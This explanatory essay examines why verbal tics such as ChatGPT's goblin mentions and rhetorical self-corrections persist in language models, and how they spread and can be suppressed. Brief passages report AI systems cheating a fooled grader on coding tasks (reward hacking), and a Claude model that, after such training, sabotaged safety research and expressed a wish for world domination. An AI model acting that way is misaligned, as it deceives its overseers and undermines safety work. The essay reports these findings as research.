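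Small tests by outsiders can miss a habit like the goblins. *goblin mode 24 hours later*, a post apparently written before OpenAI's explanation, reports putting short questions to five GPT models ten times each. GPT-5.5 never mentioned a goblin when invited to talk about fantasy and adventure, and when asked for a creature beginning with G, it said "giraffe" every time. The post concluded that the goblins probably didn't come from training on human feedback and might be a weak tendency that coding personas bring out. But if 1% of answers contain a word, a set of ten answers will lack it about 90% of the time. Naming a creature on request is also different from putting one in a metaphor about software. Data from LM Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, did show the habit.

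### Spread between prompts

A model uses one set of weights for every prompt, so training under one prompt can change its answers under others. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested how far a habit spreads. They generated answers that always mentioned goblins, then fine-tuned small models on them under one of 15 system prompts. They did the same for sycophancy, short reasoning and cheating on coding tasks, using two starting models, which produced 120 trained models. For each, they calculated the behaviour's "narrowness", its rate under the training prompt minus its average rate under the other prompts, in percentage points.

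How narrow the habit was depended heavily on the training prompt. A Llama model trained under "You are a helpful assistant" wrote "goblin" in 60.1% of answers under that prompt and 50.5% under others, a narrowness of 9.6 points. Training under a prompt called Playful Mentor, which sounds a lot like Nerdy, gave a narrowness of 61.9 points. Zhao and colleagues propose that a model has a default persona that influences its answers under every prompt, and that training changes this shared part more when the training prompt resembles the default. To test this, they measured how far the model's internal activity under each prompt was from the default before training. Habits learned under more distant prompts tended to be narrower, with average correlations of 0.72 for one starting model and 0.59 for the other.

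They also looked for the habit inside the trained models by replacing the activity at certain tokens with the untrained model's activity. In models with a narrow goblin habit, replacing it at the system prompt removed much of the habit. In the model trained as a helpful assistant, the replacement worked better at the marker that opens every answer, whatever the system prompt. This fits the idea that a broad habit depends on something all prompts share.

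On this evidence, a habit learned under the Nerdy prompt should have stayed mostly there, but OpenAI saw it spread. The results conflict less than they seem to, because Zhao and colleagues subtract one rate from another, while OpenAI compared proportional increases. If, for example, the habit's rate rose from 1% to 3% with the prompt and from 0.01% to 0.03% without it, both rates would triple, but so would the gap between them. Subtraction would therefore make the habit look more confined to the prompt, while OpenAI's comparison would show it growing equally in both settings.

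Earlier training may also matter. When Zhao and colleagues first trained a model to write about goblins with no system prompt, the narrowness of goblin training under other prompts fell from 63.5 points to 4.8. Part of that drop is expected because the model was already writing about goblins everywhere. Goblin training also reduced the narrowness of a later sycophancy habit from 20.7 points to 7.4, which is stronger evidence that earlier training matters. So if goblins in ordinary fine-tuning data had already changed OpenAI's default persona, later rewards for Nerdy answers could have spread further. OpenAI hasn't reported testing this.

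Those experiments used imitation, but the same team also used reinforcement learning to train a model on programming problems with a grader it could fool. After training under a prompt for programmers, the model cheated in 49.8% of its answers under that prompt and in 53.6% under a prompt that prohibited cheating. Rewarding a behaviour under one prompt can therefore make it just as common under another.

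Anthropic's *The persona selection model* offers a rival explanation for this kind of spread. In this account, a model first learns to simulate many characters from text, and later training refines one of them, the Assistant. Rewarding an action gives the model evidence about the Assistant's personality. When Anthropic trained Claude to cheat on coding tasks, Claude also began to sabotage safety research and express a desire for world domination, as if it had learned that the Assistant was malicious. By the same logic, rewarding mentions of goblins would suggest that the Assistant is whimsical, and a whimsical character is likely to stay whimsical when the prompt changes.

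Both explanations involve changes to shared weights, but they predict different side effects. If training makes certain words more likely, the rewarded words and closely related ones should spread. If it changes how the model represents the Assistant, other whimsical habits should appear too, including ones that earned no reward. The mentions of raccoons and pigeons could support either explanation, because OpenAI doesn't say whether those words had also earned higher scores. Counting puns or silly names in ordinary answers before and after Nerdy training would better distinguish the two.

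The persona account also implies that asking for a behaviour should limit its spread, since following instructions reveals little about character. Anthropic found that Claude no longer developed the wider misbehaviour when the training prompt included an explicit request to cheat. The goblins fit this less well, because the Nerdy prompt contained a request for playful language and they still spread to answers without that prompt, though one could reply that it never mentioned goblins. Zhao and colleagues tried the same technique on their programming task, where it only partly worked. The model still cheated in 23% to 45% of answers, depending on the prompt, compared with 42% to 55% after ordinary training. Anthropic is confident that its account captures an important part of how assistants behave, but less sure how complete it is and whether it will still hold as developers expand reinforcement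 learning and other later training.

### Inheritance through training data

Habits can also pass to a new model through answers that an older model wrote. According to Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design*, companies keep some of these answers because they solved a checkable problem. Any mentions of goblins in those answers stay in the new model's training data.

Filtering out the unwanted phrase may not be enough. Forethought reports experiments in which a student model trained on answers expressing a liking for something picked up that liking, even after other models had filtered the data specifically for signs of it. In other experiments, a student picked up a teacher's intentions after researchers had removed every case in which the teacher acted on them. Attitudes and intentions can affect a text in many small ways, whereas a word such as "goblin" is much easier to remove.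 Forethought expects that developers can usually overcome a narrow, easily noticed habit with training data that counters it. But filtering out the word might leave the whimsical style that produced it.

Web text is another possible source. Forethought describes experiments in which models read about how AIs misbehave and then behaved that way themselves, although later training removed most of the effect. It suggests that a model might also pick up what people write about "ChatGPT" or "Claude" in particular. After April 2026, that would include many jokes about ChatGPT and goblins. Nobody seems to have tested whether such jokes affect a model's style. A developer who filtered only its own models' answers out of the training data would leave the jokes in.

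Users can also keep a habit alive. Forethought notes that OpenAI found it hard to withdraw GPT-4o, partly because users were attached to mannerisms that are difficult to describe. OpenAI also published a command that lets people run Codex without the goblin ban. A developer may therefore have reasons to keep a tic that irritates some users. The tic's survival would then be a product decision, not evidence that habits fade slowly once the reward is removed.

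### What each remedy can test

Each remedy changes a different part of the process that produces a phrase, so its success or failure can help locate the habit.

| Remedy | What changes | What a large fall would show |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | The prompt | The model can answer without the phrase, though it may still be the default |
| Filtered data | The examples that a model imitates | Those examples had been teaching or maintaining the habit |
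| Changed reward | The scores in further training | The habit can weaken when its reward changes |
| Retraining on alternatives | The weights, with direct examples of other wording | New training can override the habit, whatever caused it |

These interpretations require changing one thing at a time. Changing the reward is the only direct test of whether a habit persists after its reward ends, and it has the least evidence behind it. The work on repairing reward models with counterfactual data, for example, did not go on to train an assistant with them. The result may also depend on whether the new reward is neutral or negative. A neutral reward gives a saturated phrase no average push downwards, and even under a negative reward the phrase may fade very slowly.

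Zhao and colleagues tested a way to stop a habit from spreading to other prompts. While training under one prompt, they penalized changes to the answers the model gives without a system prompt. In the Llama model, this cut the goblin rate under other prompts from 50.5% to 6.1%, while the rate under the training prompt rose slightly, from 60.1% to 64.0%. In the programming experiment, it reduced cheating to 0.2% or less under every prompt and kept most of the gain in accuracy. A similar penalty might have confined the goblins to the Nerdy personality. But it preserves what the default persona already does, so it would help keep goblins in a model that had already inherited them.

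### Measuring and suppressing a figure of speech

Boggia tried several remedies for epanorthosis, a figure of speech in which a speaker corrects a statement, usually replacing it with a grander one, as in "This is not a course. It is a journey of transformation." He first measured how often people and three sizes of Claude (Haiku, Sonnet and Opus) used it in English. The table gives uses per 10,000 words.

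| Kind of writing | People | Claude | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.00 |
| Journalism | 2.4 | 2.0 | 0.89 |
| Academic abstract | 3.6 | 7.8 | 0.28 |
| Fiction | 7.5 | 4.1 | 0.38 |
| Informal questions and answers | 8.2 | 1.3 | 0.05 |
| Argument | 17.2 | 22.0 | 0.37 |
| Speeches | 14.9 | 33.5 | 0.03 |
| Promotional text | no sample | 26.4 | none |

The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if people and models used the figure equally often. With seven comparisons, a common correction would require a p-value below about 0.007, and neither of the two smallest p-values is close to that. Boggia acknowledges this and calls the result a first signal. The samples are also small, with only 17 passages of a few hundred words from Claude's speeches. Many of the human speeches date from the 19th or early 20th century, so some of the difference may reflect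 changing fashions in oratory. All three models come from one developer, which makes it hard to generalise to other developers' models.

The counting method also produces false hits, especially in human text. Boggia checked an Italian version against 206 passages that two people had labelled with only fair agreement (kappa 0.35). In text written by models, 82% of the program's hits were real corrections, which works out at 18 of 22. In human text, only 17% were, or 5 of 29, since people often use the same words for ordinary contrasts. If the English version has the same weakness, the true difference in speeches could be several times the measured one, and part of the apparent human lead in informal answers could come from false hits.

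To test the first remedy, Boggia had the Claude models write 72 Italian texts, half of them with a one-line instruction to write affirmatively and avoid correcting themselves. With the instruction, the rate per 10,000 words fell by 72% in speeches, from 39.6 to 10.9 (p = 0.03), and by 70% in arguments, from 56.9 to 17.2 (p = 0.004). It fell by 48% in promotional text, but that change could easily be due to chance.

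Boggia's claim that the instruction brought the models back to roughly the human rate is true only of their average. He puts the human rate at about 14 for speeches and 12 for arguments. Sonnet and Opus fell to zero, while Haiku's rate roughly halved. If the three wrote similar amounts, their average of 10.9 means Haiku was still at about 33. None of the three was close to the human rate in speeches.

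The result shows that the larger models can write these texts without the figure but use it by default. The instruction doesn't change the weights, so the result isn't evidence that the default has changed. Instructions also don't always work this well. Zhao and colleagues trained a model to accept harmful requests, then gave it a system prompt telling it to refuse them. It still accepted 26.2% of them, whereas the model without that training accepted none with the same prompt.

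Two other methods also left the model's weights unchanged. Choosing the one with the fewest corrections from six answers reduced the overall rate from 59.9 to 20.9, and having the model rewrite its draft reduced it to zero. Both figures come from six prompts, with no significance test.

### A dial for the habit

Boggia next tried to change Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open 7-billion-parameter model, by training an adapter, a small set of extra weights that can be attached to a model or removed. An adapter trained with DPO on 570 pairs of emphatic and plain answers learned to rank the pairs correctly, but the rate on new prompts rose from 60.3 to 68.9. Supervised fine-tuning on 797 plain answers cut the rate from 75.4 to 1.7. The two attempts also differed in data and settings, so the training method may not account for all of the difference.

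The adapter's effect is adjustable. The model runs on W + αΔW, where W is the original weights and ΔW is the adapter's change to them. Setting α to 0 turns the adapter off, and setting it to 1 applies it fully. Boggia measured the rate per 10,000 words at five values of α.

| α | Speeches | Promotional text | Arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64.5 | 68.5 | 51.3 |
| 0.25 | 33.3 | 96.0 | 38.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.0 | 32.7 | 37.5 |
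| 0.75 | 0.0 | 7.7 | 12.3 |
| 1 | 0.0 | 14.1 | 0.0 |

At 0.75, the rate in arguments almost exactly matches Boggia's human figure of 12. The rate in speeches would match the human figure at a setting between 0.25 and 0.5, where it passes 14. The rate in promotional text first rose, from 68.5 to 96.0 at the lowest setting. Each number comes from only 12 texts from two prompts, so some of these jumps may be noise.

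A bigger concern is that the target may be wrong. The human figure for arguments comes from one author, the 18th-century writer Cesare Beccaria, and from a program that usually miscounts ordinary human contrasts as corrections. If 17% of the program's hits in Beccaria are real, the human rate is about 2 per 10,000 words. If 82% of its hits in the model's text are real, the model's rate at the dial's matching setting is about 10 per 10,000 words, roughly five times the human rate. This is only a rough estimate because the percentages come from other texts, but the program needs fixing before anyone can say that the dial matches human use.

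Boggia also read some of the answers but didn't otherwise measure whether the adapter changed their content. The experiment still shows that several hundred plain examples can override a strong habit in a small model. It can't show whether the habit would have faded without its reward, because the examples taught the model to write something else.

### Suppressing thousands of phrases

*Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025) targets a much longer list of habits. The researchers had each model write 2,000 pieces of fiction and compared the wording with human text. In the fiction from Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, the name "Elara" appeared about 85,500 times as often as in human writing. The researchers then compared several ways of suppressing up to 8,000 such patterns.

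Their first tool works while the model is writing. When a banned phrase appears, the program goes back to the phrase's first token, lowers that token's probability and chooses again. The new probability is

p_new = p_old × 10^(−10s)

where s runs from 0 (no ban) to 1 (in effect, a complete ban). At full strength, this removed every banned pattern, and a separate version removed every "it's not X, it's Y" that its search patterns could detect. But all the backtracking makes writing slow. Output fell by 69% with a list of 1,000 patterns and by 96% with 8,000.

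They therefore trained the suppression into the model. Their method, final token preference optimization (FTPO), changes the model's choice at the point where a banned phrase would begin. After "Princess", for example, it lowers the score of "Elara" and raises those of several alternatives, such as "Nadia" and "Freya". This adjustment stops once an alternative leads by a set margin, and a penalty limits changes to all other tokens. Each training example targets one token, so it doesn't reward or penalize the rest of the story.

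| Method and number of banned patterns | Reduction in banned patterns | Writing score |
|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma | none | 67.8 |
| FTPO, 2,000 | 92% | 68.9 |
| FTPO, 8,000 | 83% | 67.5 |
| DPO, 2,000 | 82% | 63.0 |
| DPO, 8,000 | 81% | 54.6 |

The DPO runs, which used the same single-token pairs, suppressed most of the patterns, whereas Boggia's DPO on whole answers made the figure of speech he studied more common. Precise targeting may explain the difference, though the two studies also used different models, languages and amounts of data. A language model assigned the writing scores, so they are a limited guide to what human readers would think.

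Paech and colleagues stopped most of the phrases from appearing by training only Gemma's last five layers and its output layer. This doesn't show that the habits came from those layers. The earlier layers were unchanged and may still make the name "Elara" more likely, with the later ones now counteracting them. A researcher could test this by training the model further on unrelated text, with no reward for the old phrases, and checking whether they return.

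### Do new tics replace the old ones?

Removing a phrase makes something else more likely, because the probabilities still add up to one. Suppose a model opens 90% of its answers with "Great question", 8% with "Good point" and 2% with something else. If a ban removes "Great question" and leaves the others in proportion, "Good point" will open 80% of answers, so the ban will have replaced one stock phrase with another.

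According to Antislop's settings file, extra rounds of analysis "catch slop that emerges after the initial set is banned". But the published settings for a list of 2,000 patterns add no new patterns in later rounds. The reductions in the table also count only patterns on the original list, so a new favourite pattern wouldn't affect them. Paech and colleagues cite an earlier benchmark in which models got around bans by changing spellings slightly or using closely related word forms.

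Other measurements suggest that new tics replaced the old ones only to a limited extent. FTPO kept the variety of Gemma's vocabulary between 95% and 101% of its original level, while DPO reduced it to between 74% and 91%. This may be because FTPO promotes several alternatives at once, whereas DPO promotes one per example. When the researchers compared models by their most overused words and phrases, a Gemma trained with FTPO was closer to human writers than any other model they tested. A single new tic could still go unnoticed in averages like these, but comparing the trained model's ranked list of overused phrases with the original's would reveal it.

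The goblin case leaves the same question open, because OpenAI has published no measurements of what replaced the goblins. OpenAI found raccoons and ogres in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, which suggests that the habit was already broader than goblins before anyone banned them. The instruction in Codex covers all animals and creatures, so the model can't obey it by switching to another animal, but it could still switch to pirates or wizards.

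### Do bans remove proper uses too?

Crude bans on stock phrases also block legitimate words. If a model splits "catatonic" into "cat" and "atonic", banning the first token blocks every other word that begins with "cat". Banning 8,000 patterns this way reduced Gemma's writing score to 28. Filtering training data carries a similar risk. Most of the mentions of frogs that OpenAI found were legitimate, so a filter that removed them all would have deleted mostly good examples.

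Paech and colleagues weakened the ban to try to allow proper uses of listed words. In their example, "tapestry" is on the list and a user asks for an essay about weaving tapestries. At one point, "tapestry" has a probability of 99%, and the next candidate, "mural", has 0.05%. A ban of strength s = 0.2 lowers "tapestry" to 0.99%. The program also discards any candidate less than a tenth as likely as the leader. "Mural" is still below that limit, so the program uses "tapestry".

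This method treats a word as needed when it has no likely alternative, but a very strong habit can also leave no likely alternative. If a model opened nearly every answer with "great question", and no other opening had even a 0.1% chance, the ban would let the phrase through every time. A stronger ban would catch it, but would also block more of the words that answers need.

The researchers tested whether proper uses survive by asking models to write a story containing a banned phrase exactly three times. With s = 0.4, their program suppressed about 90% of the banned patterns in ordinary writing and still allowed them fully when the prompt asked for them. This is a good result, but the test is easy because the prompt names the phrase. Users seldom ask for a sentence like "it's not the CPU, it's the disk". A user is more likely to mention that a colleague blames the CPU, and the assistant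 has to recognise that the contrast would help.

Neither Paech and colleagues nor Boggia tested that kind of need. At full strength, Boggia's adapter removed every detected correction from arguments, where people do correct mistaken views. Some of the lost corrections were probably useful, but counting phrases can't identify them. Another test would be to ask about slow servers, with and without a user who wrongly blames the CPU. A good remedy would remove the contrast only where nobody blames the CPU, or at least ensure the answer still corrects the mistake in other words.

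## Do theories of habit in animals and people explain the persistence?

Animals and people also persist in behaviour that no longer benefits them, and psychologists have several explanations for this. Some apply fairly well to a language model, because they concern what a learner has the chance to discover. Others depend on something a model lacks, such as hunger.

### Pigeons fed by a clock

In *'Superstition' in the Pigeon* (1948), Skinner fed hungry pigeons on a timer, regardless of what they did. A food hopper swung into reach for five seconds at a time, typically every 15 seconds. Six of the eight birds developed a clear routine. One turned anticlockwise two or three times between feedings, another kept thrusting its head into an upper corner of the cage, and two swung their heads like pendulums.

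Skinner attributed the birds' habits to coincidence. If a bird happens to be turning when food arrives, it turns more often, and is then more likely to be turning when the next food arrives. A stock phrase could start the same way, if it happened to appear in a few answers that scored well. Which phrase took hold would then depend on luck, so training several copies of a model should produce different habits.

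Staddon and Simmelhag (1971), in *The "Superstition" Experiment*, repeated the procedure and recorded what the birds did in each second between feedings. In the first few sessions, three of the four birds that got free food spent more time with their heads in the food opening than on anything else. They were also doing this most often when food arrived, so by Skinner's reasoning the behavior should have become stronger. Instead, they abruptly switched to pecking at the wall around the opening. One bird switched in its eighth session, though it hadn't pecked in its first seven. The more eccentric movements, such as flapping and turning in circles, mostly came soon after a feeding, when no more food was due. Food seldom followed these movements, so accidental reward can't easily explain them.

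Food makes pigeons peck, and Staddon and Simmelhag suggest that a bird starts pecking in advance once it has learned when to expect food. They accept that this doesn't fit every case, and propose more broadly that reward selects from behaviour that the situation already brings out. Timberlake and Lucas (1985) ran a similar experiment and also found that their birds behaved much alike just before feeding, which is hard to explain by luck. Skinner kept to his view. In a passage quoted by the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Upon Further Reflection*, he says he is "quite sure" of what he saw and has often repeated it in lectures.

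If Staddon and Simmelhag are right, copies of a model should tend to settle on wording that the starting model already favours. Experiments with uninformative rewards give this some support. Qwen2.5-Math models often write out a solution as computer code without running it. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that training with rewards that carried little or no information about which answers were right raised this already common habit from 65% of answers to over 90%. Researchers still disagree about the cause, but *Checking the Checkers* finds agreement that a model's strong existing tendencies can outweigh the reward.

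Uninformative rewards sometimes leave a habit in place without strengthening it. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) reports that rewarding correct answers to logic puzzles made a related Qwen model write less code, while random rewards had no significant effect on how much code it wrote.

The effect of random reward also depends on the prompt. Mao and colleagues gave an OLMo model random rewards for answering "questions" made of random tokens. When the prompt kept its instruction to solve a mathematics problem, the best of 32 runs raised accuracy on real problems from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, accuracy never went above 23%. The experiment measured accuracy rather than wording, but the result is consistent with the idea that random reward can strengthen only the behaviour that a situation elicits. Luck also plays a part, since runs with the same prompt had very different final scores.

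### Pressing a lever for unwanted food

Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson devised a way to tell whether an animal acts to get a reward or out of habit. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) describes the method. A hungry rat learns to press a lever for food pellets. The researcher then makes the pellets unattractive, by letting the rat eat its fill or by pairing them with nausea, and puts the rat back with the lever. No pellets arrive during this test, so the rat can't learn anything new from pressing. After moderate training, rats press less for food they no longer want. After long training, they keep pressing, and psychologists call this a habit because the surroundings trigger the press regardless of what the food is now worth.

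Long practice may not itself cause habits. Dickinson argued in 1985 that a well-practised rat presses so steadily that it no longer experiences the link between how much it presses and how much food it gets. In a 2011 experiment by Klossek and colleagues, participants performed actions to see film clips and then watched one clip until they tired of it. Those who had learned by choosing between two actions avoided the one that produced the tiresome clip. Those who had practised one action at a time chose both equally, although they had performed each action as often as the first group.

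Dickinson's explanation carries over well to reinforcement learning, where a phrase that appears in nearly every answer also leaves few answers without it for comparison. But a rat in this position stops taking the value of the food into account, whereas training still corrects the model, though slowly.

Researchers have had trouble producing such habits in people. In one of five attempts by de Wit and colleagues, 74 students pressed foot pedals to avoid shocks to their wrists. One group practised twice with each warning signal and the other 33 times. The researchers then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist. Pedal presses for that wrist fell by 74% on average, compared with 2% for the other wrist. The longer practice made no significant difference. In another attempt, students earned fictitious coins and then learned that a stock market crash had made some of the coins worthless. Practising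 a response 160 times instead of 32 didn't make it more habitual.

One reason may be that people can override a habit when they have time to think. In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) describe experiments in which people showed habits when forced to respond quickly, but not when they had longer to prepare. Their own study of 107 students had no time pressure, and an outcome that had earned the students money later cost them money. Three days of training produced no more habitual behaviour than one. The students who kept working for the outcome after this change were more likely to have misunderstood it. Some apparent habits in earlier studies may therefore have been sensible attempts to get food that people still wanted.

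*The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2025) reports that a second kind of test also has trouble detecting habits in people. In this test, a response prevents the reward it used to bring. But *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* reports that longer training did produce habits in a phone game that people played in daily life. The more engaged players were less prone to habits even though they had practised more, so repetition alone is a poor explanation even for human habits.

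A language model has no hunger to satisfy, and it never encounters its reward as a rat encounters a pellet, because the score only determines how training changes its weights. A researcher can still devalue a phrase's effect on readers, much as de Wit and colleagues devalued coins, by telling the model that the user dislikes compliments. Boggia's larger models dropped a figure of speech at once when told not to use it, but a model can obey such a ban without connecting the phrase to any effect. If a model drops "great question" after being told only that the user dislikes compliments, it must be linking the phrase to its effect in some way.

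Nobody appears to have published a devaluation test of stock phrases. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) comes fairly close. It examines whether a grid-navigating agent behaves the same when the layout changes but the difficulty doesn't, and what can be learned about the agent's goal from its internal activity. The paper warns that an agent can fail because it lacks the ability rather than the goal. A devaluation test of phrases would need a similar check, such as asking the model which openings this user would dislike. Making the model answer without a chain of thought would be the nearest equivalent to time pressure.

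### What happens when the reward stops

One of Skinner's pigeons, fed once a minute regardless of what it did, developed a hop from its right foot to its left. He turned off the feeder and counted more than 10,000 hops before the bird almost stopped. When he turned the feeder back on, the hop returned within a few feedings. He extinguished the hop a second time and resumed feeding, but the bird began walking around the cage instead and never went back to hopping.

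When reward stops, animals generally keep responding longer if it had been occasional than if it had followed every response. Psychologists call this the partial reinforcement effect. One explanation is that the end of occasional reward is harder to notice. An animal that has always got food can tell after a single failure that something has changed. If each lever press used to have a one in ten chance of bringing food, ten failures in a row would happen about 35% of the time by chance.

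The simple gradient calculation predicts no such effect. A phrase rewarded on only a quarter of occasions takes four times as long to climb to a 90% rate as one rewarded every time. But both end at the same logit, and in this calculation past training affects unlearning only through the logit, so a model would unlearn both at the same speed.

Even extinction, the fading of a behavior after its reward stops, doesn't automatically carry over to AI assistants. A pigeon gives up hopping after the food stops, but if a phrase doesn't affect reward, reward training on average makes it neither more nor less common. Only some other influence, such as the penalty for departing from the reference model, could make it steadily rarer.

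A penalty can also make a trained response fade. In *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity*, Schulz (2026) trained pairs of identical copies of a small language model that had learned to answer "B, then A" in a simple game. One copy usually earned a point for "B, then A". Its twin received the same points at the same moments whatever it answered, and both lost 0.2 points each time they began with B. Over eight pairs, the copies whose answers mattered gave the old answer in 4,039 of 4,096 games, while their twins gave it in only 634. A trained response can therefore fade within 64 updates when it is penalized and brings no benefit. Animals usually face a similar penalty in the effort a response takes, but a model may face none for a stock phrase.

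Schulz also found that a model's weights can retain more of its history than its current answers show. In a second experiment, both copies trained on the same prearranged answers and received the same number of rewards, but only one copy's rewards followed a particular answer. That copy then learned a new task faster in all 16 pairs, by an average of 8.7 percentage points over the first eight updates. He suggests that training with noisy rewards might make a model slower to correct later. If so, something like the partial reinforcement effect could occur after all, for reasons that the single-logit calculation omits. The evidence comes from small models playing button games, and none of it concerns phrases.

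Extinction in animals seems to suppress a response without erasing what the animal learned, which would explain why Skinner's bird resumed hopping so quickly. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*. They trained models on sequences from an artificial grammar, then fine-tuned them on sequences that used only half of its rules. The models soon almost stopped producing the dropped rules. But when a dropped rule appeared in their input, their internal activity still represented it as equivalent to the remaining rules, and this lasted for orders of magnitude more training steps than producing the dropped rules did.

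The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, also affected the two kinds of forgetting differently. Halving it would roughly double the time a model took to stop using a rule, but quadruple the time it took to lose the internal representation. Luo and colleagues attribute the slower loss to accumulated noise in the updates. They saw a similar delay in a model that had learned two languages and then trained on only one. Both experiments used imitation, so they support the idea that a model can suppress a rule without erasing it, but they don't test what happens when a reward ends.

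Fast relearning is another sign that earlier learning remains. *Lost but not erased* (2026) studied speech models that had learned one language and then switched to another. Measured by the number of steps needed, they had a head start in relearning the first. A retired phrase might return quickly for the same reason if a later reward favoured it.

A behaviour can return quickly without having survived in the model. In *Outside the Purview of the Reward* (2026), a model that had learned to extract answers from passages in Indian languages scored 50.4 on a measure of word overlap. Twenty steps of training on a judge's scores cut this to 17.7. Another 20 steps, which trained the model to imitate its earlier self with no task reward, raised it to 47.1. The earlier model supplied the behaviour in this case, much as old answers can teach a new assistant to mention goblins. A test for surviving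 traces therefore has to give an untrained copy the same lessons for comparison.

An extinguished response can also return when the setting changes. A rat that learns to press a lever in one chamber, then stops in a second chamber where pressing earns nothing, often starts again when returned to the first. Psychologists call this renewal. A phrase could return in a similar way if developers trained it out of a model under one system prompt and tested the model under another. Zhao and colleagues' finding that some habits stay largely confined to their training prompt makes this plausible. In animals, a response can come back even without a change of setting. Epstein (1980), in *Resurgence of Responding after Cessation of Response Independent Reinforcement*, describes pigeons that had almost stopped pecking at a dot of light while food arrived whether or not they pecked. They resumed pecking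 when the food stopped.

In animals, an extinguished response can partly return with time alone, an effect called spontaneous recovery. A released model's weights stay fixed, so a tic can neither be extinguished through use nor recover in this way.

A model can still adapt within a single conversation. *Attention as Conditioning* (2025) tested this in simplified transformers by presenting a cue paired with an outcome and then the cue alone, all within one input. The cue-only examples removed 97% of the response when the model updated its memory by correcting prediction errors, but none when it only strengthened links between things that occurred together. No version showed real recovery of the response after a delay. An assistant that drops "great question" after a complaint may be adapting only within that conversation, and will use the phrase again in the next one.

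### When a means becomes an end

Allport (1937) argued in *The Functional Autonomy of Motives* that something people first do as a means to an end can become a motive of its own. For example, a sailor goes to sea to earn a living, becomes a wealthy banker and still longs for the sea. A good craftsman can't bring himself to do a sloppy job, even when careful work loses him money. Allport called such motives functionally autonomous, because they no longer depend on the needs that started them.

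Some of Allport's evidence came from animals. Rats that had learned a task when hungry often kept performing it when full, an earlier finding similar to the devaluation result. In another experiment, a researcher irritated rats' ears, and the rats were still making extra cleaning movements a month later, when no irritation was visible under a microscope. Allport also cited factory workers who kept up a faster pace after their employers withdrew the bonus for it. These examples show that the behavior persisted, but a habit could explain them just as well as a motive could.

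Behaviourists could reply that old stimuli still trigger the behaviour. For example, an angler might want to go fishing on any warm day because the weather resembles that of earlier trips. Allport thought this made people's interests depend too much on chance and couldn't explain why people overcome obstacles to pursue them. The psychologist William McDougall raised a harder objection to the idea that means turn into motives. He asked why perfectly practised skills such as walking and dressing don't then acquire more and more driving force.

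Allport largely accepted the point. A learner is eager to practise driving, but once driving is automatic it becomes a way to get somewhere. He concluded that only skills a person is still developing can motivate them, and that interests such as art or science last because nobody ever finishes with them. His revised theory fits stock phrases poorly, because a model has nothing to perfect in "Great question". The phrase is much more like walking than like the sailor's longing.

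Functional autonomy still describes detachment well, since in both people and models a behaviour outlives its first function. Crediting a model with a motive would require evidence that it pursues the same end by other means. If a ban on "great question" simply leaves the model with its other openings, other compliments should become more common only in proportion to their earlier share. A much larger rise would suggest that training had strengthened praise in general, but a broad tendency in the weights would explain that result without any desire to praise.

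### An experiment on identical copies

Researchers could use copies of one model to compare these explanations under conditions that can't be arranged with animals. They could choose a phrase that doesn't affect the quality of answers and give a reward bonus for it under one system prompt until it appears in 90% of answers. Some copies would get the bonus every time they used the phrase. Others would get it a random quarter of the time and train for longer, so that all copies reached the same rate. The researchers would then stop the bonus and continue training under a second prompt, with no penalty for diverging from the reference model. For some copies, using the phrase would now slightly reduce the reward.

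| Test | Single-logit gradient account | Typical result in animals |
|---|---|---|
| The bonus stops and the phrase costs nothing | No average change | Decline |
| The phrase has a small cost, after constant or occasional bonuses | Equally fast decline | Slower decline after occasional reward |
| A pause without training | No change | Partial return |
| A return to the first prompt | No change | Return of the response |
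| The bonus resumes | Same speed as first learning from that rate | Faster than first learning |

The tests with the first prompt and the resumed bonus are the most informative. A real model has billions of weights, and the work on prompts and relearning gives reason to expect the phrase to return in both tests. That would show that the single-logit account is too simple. A difference between constant and occasional bonuses would be more surprising, and it would matter in practice because human raters reward any given phrase only some of the time.

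The same copies could take a devaluation test before the bonus stops. Half the prompts would mention that the user dislikes compliments, and the other half that the user dislikes offers of further help. A model that responds to the effects of its phrases should drop the disliked kind and keep the other. To test Dickinson's idea, the researcher would train one group on a mixture of answers with and without the phrase, and another almost entirely on answers with it. Both groups would be rewarded for using the phrase the same number of times. If the second group used the phrase more often when the user disliked it, the phrase would resemble the overtrained rat's lever press.

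## Can wording that looks empty still do work for the model?

A phrase that tells the reader nothing can still be useful if writing it helps the model reach the right answer. Researchers have tested this for several kinds of wording by banning words or cutting out parts of the text.

### What an extra token gives the model

A language model passes every token through a fixed number of layers, say 50, and picks the next token from the output of the last one. Writing an extra token before answering can help in two ways. It gives the model another pass through the 50 layers, and later tokens can use what the model computed in that pass. The extra token is also fed back into the first layer, so a word such as "seven" can carry a result from the end of one pass to the start of the next.

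The second benefit depends on which word the model writes. If it writes ten words of working, each building on the last, the longest chain of computation can run through 11 passes, or 550 layers. If it writes ten dots, it gets the same number of passes, but the longest chain is still only 50 layers, because a dot carries no result back to the first layer. Dots can therefore help with work that the model can do in parallel, such as comparing many pairs of numbers, but they can't lengthen the chain for a calculation in which each step needs the previous result.

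Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* reports that researchers at New York University showed in 2024 that strings of dots could, for some purposes, replace a readable chain of thought. William Merrill, one of the researchers, told the magazine that nothing guarantees that a chain of thought means anything.

The result doesn't show that an assistant benefits from writing "great question". A model has to learn to use such pauses, and one that has already written thousands of tokens of reasoning gains little from a few more. If the model only needed a pause, other words of the same length would work as well, so that need couldn't explain why an assistant keeps using the same phrases.

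Even text that looks like reasoning may not need to be correct. Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University replaced a model's correct working with wrong or irrelevant working, and the model did no worse on a formal reasoning task. Kambhampati compares such text to the words people mumble to jog their memory, where related words may help but the exact ones hardly matter. The researchers who spoke to Quanta Magazine agreed that negative results, especially from small open models, may not apply to the newest commercial ones.

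### Taking away "wait"

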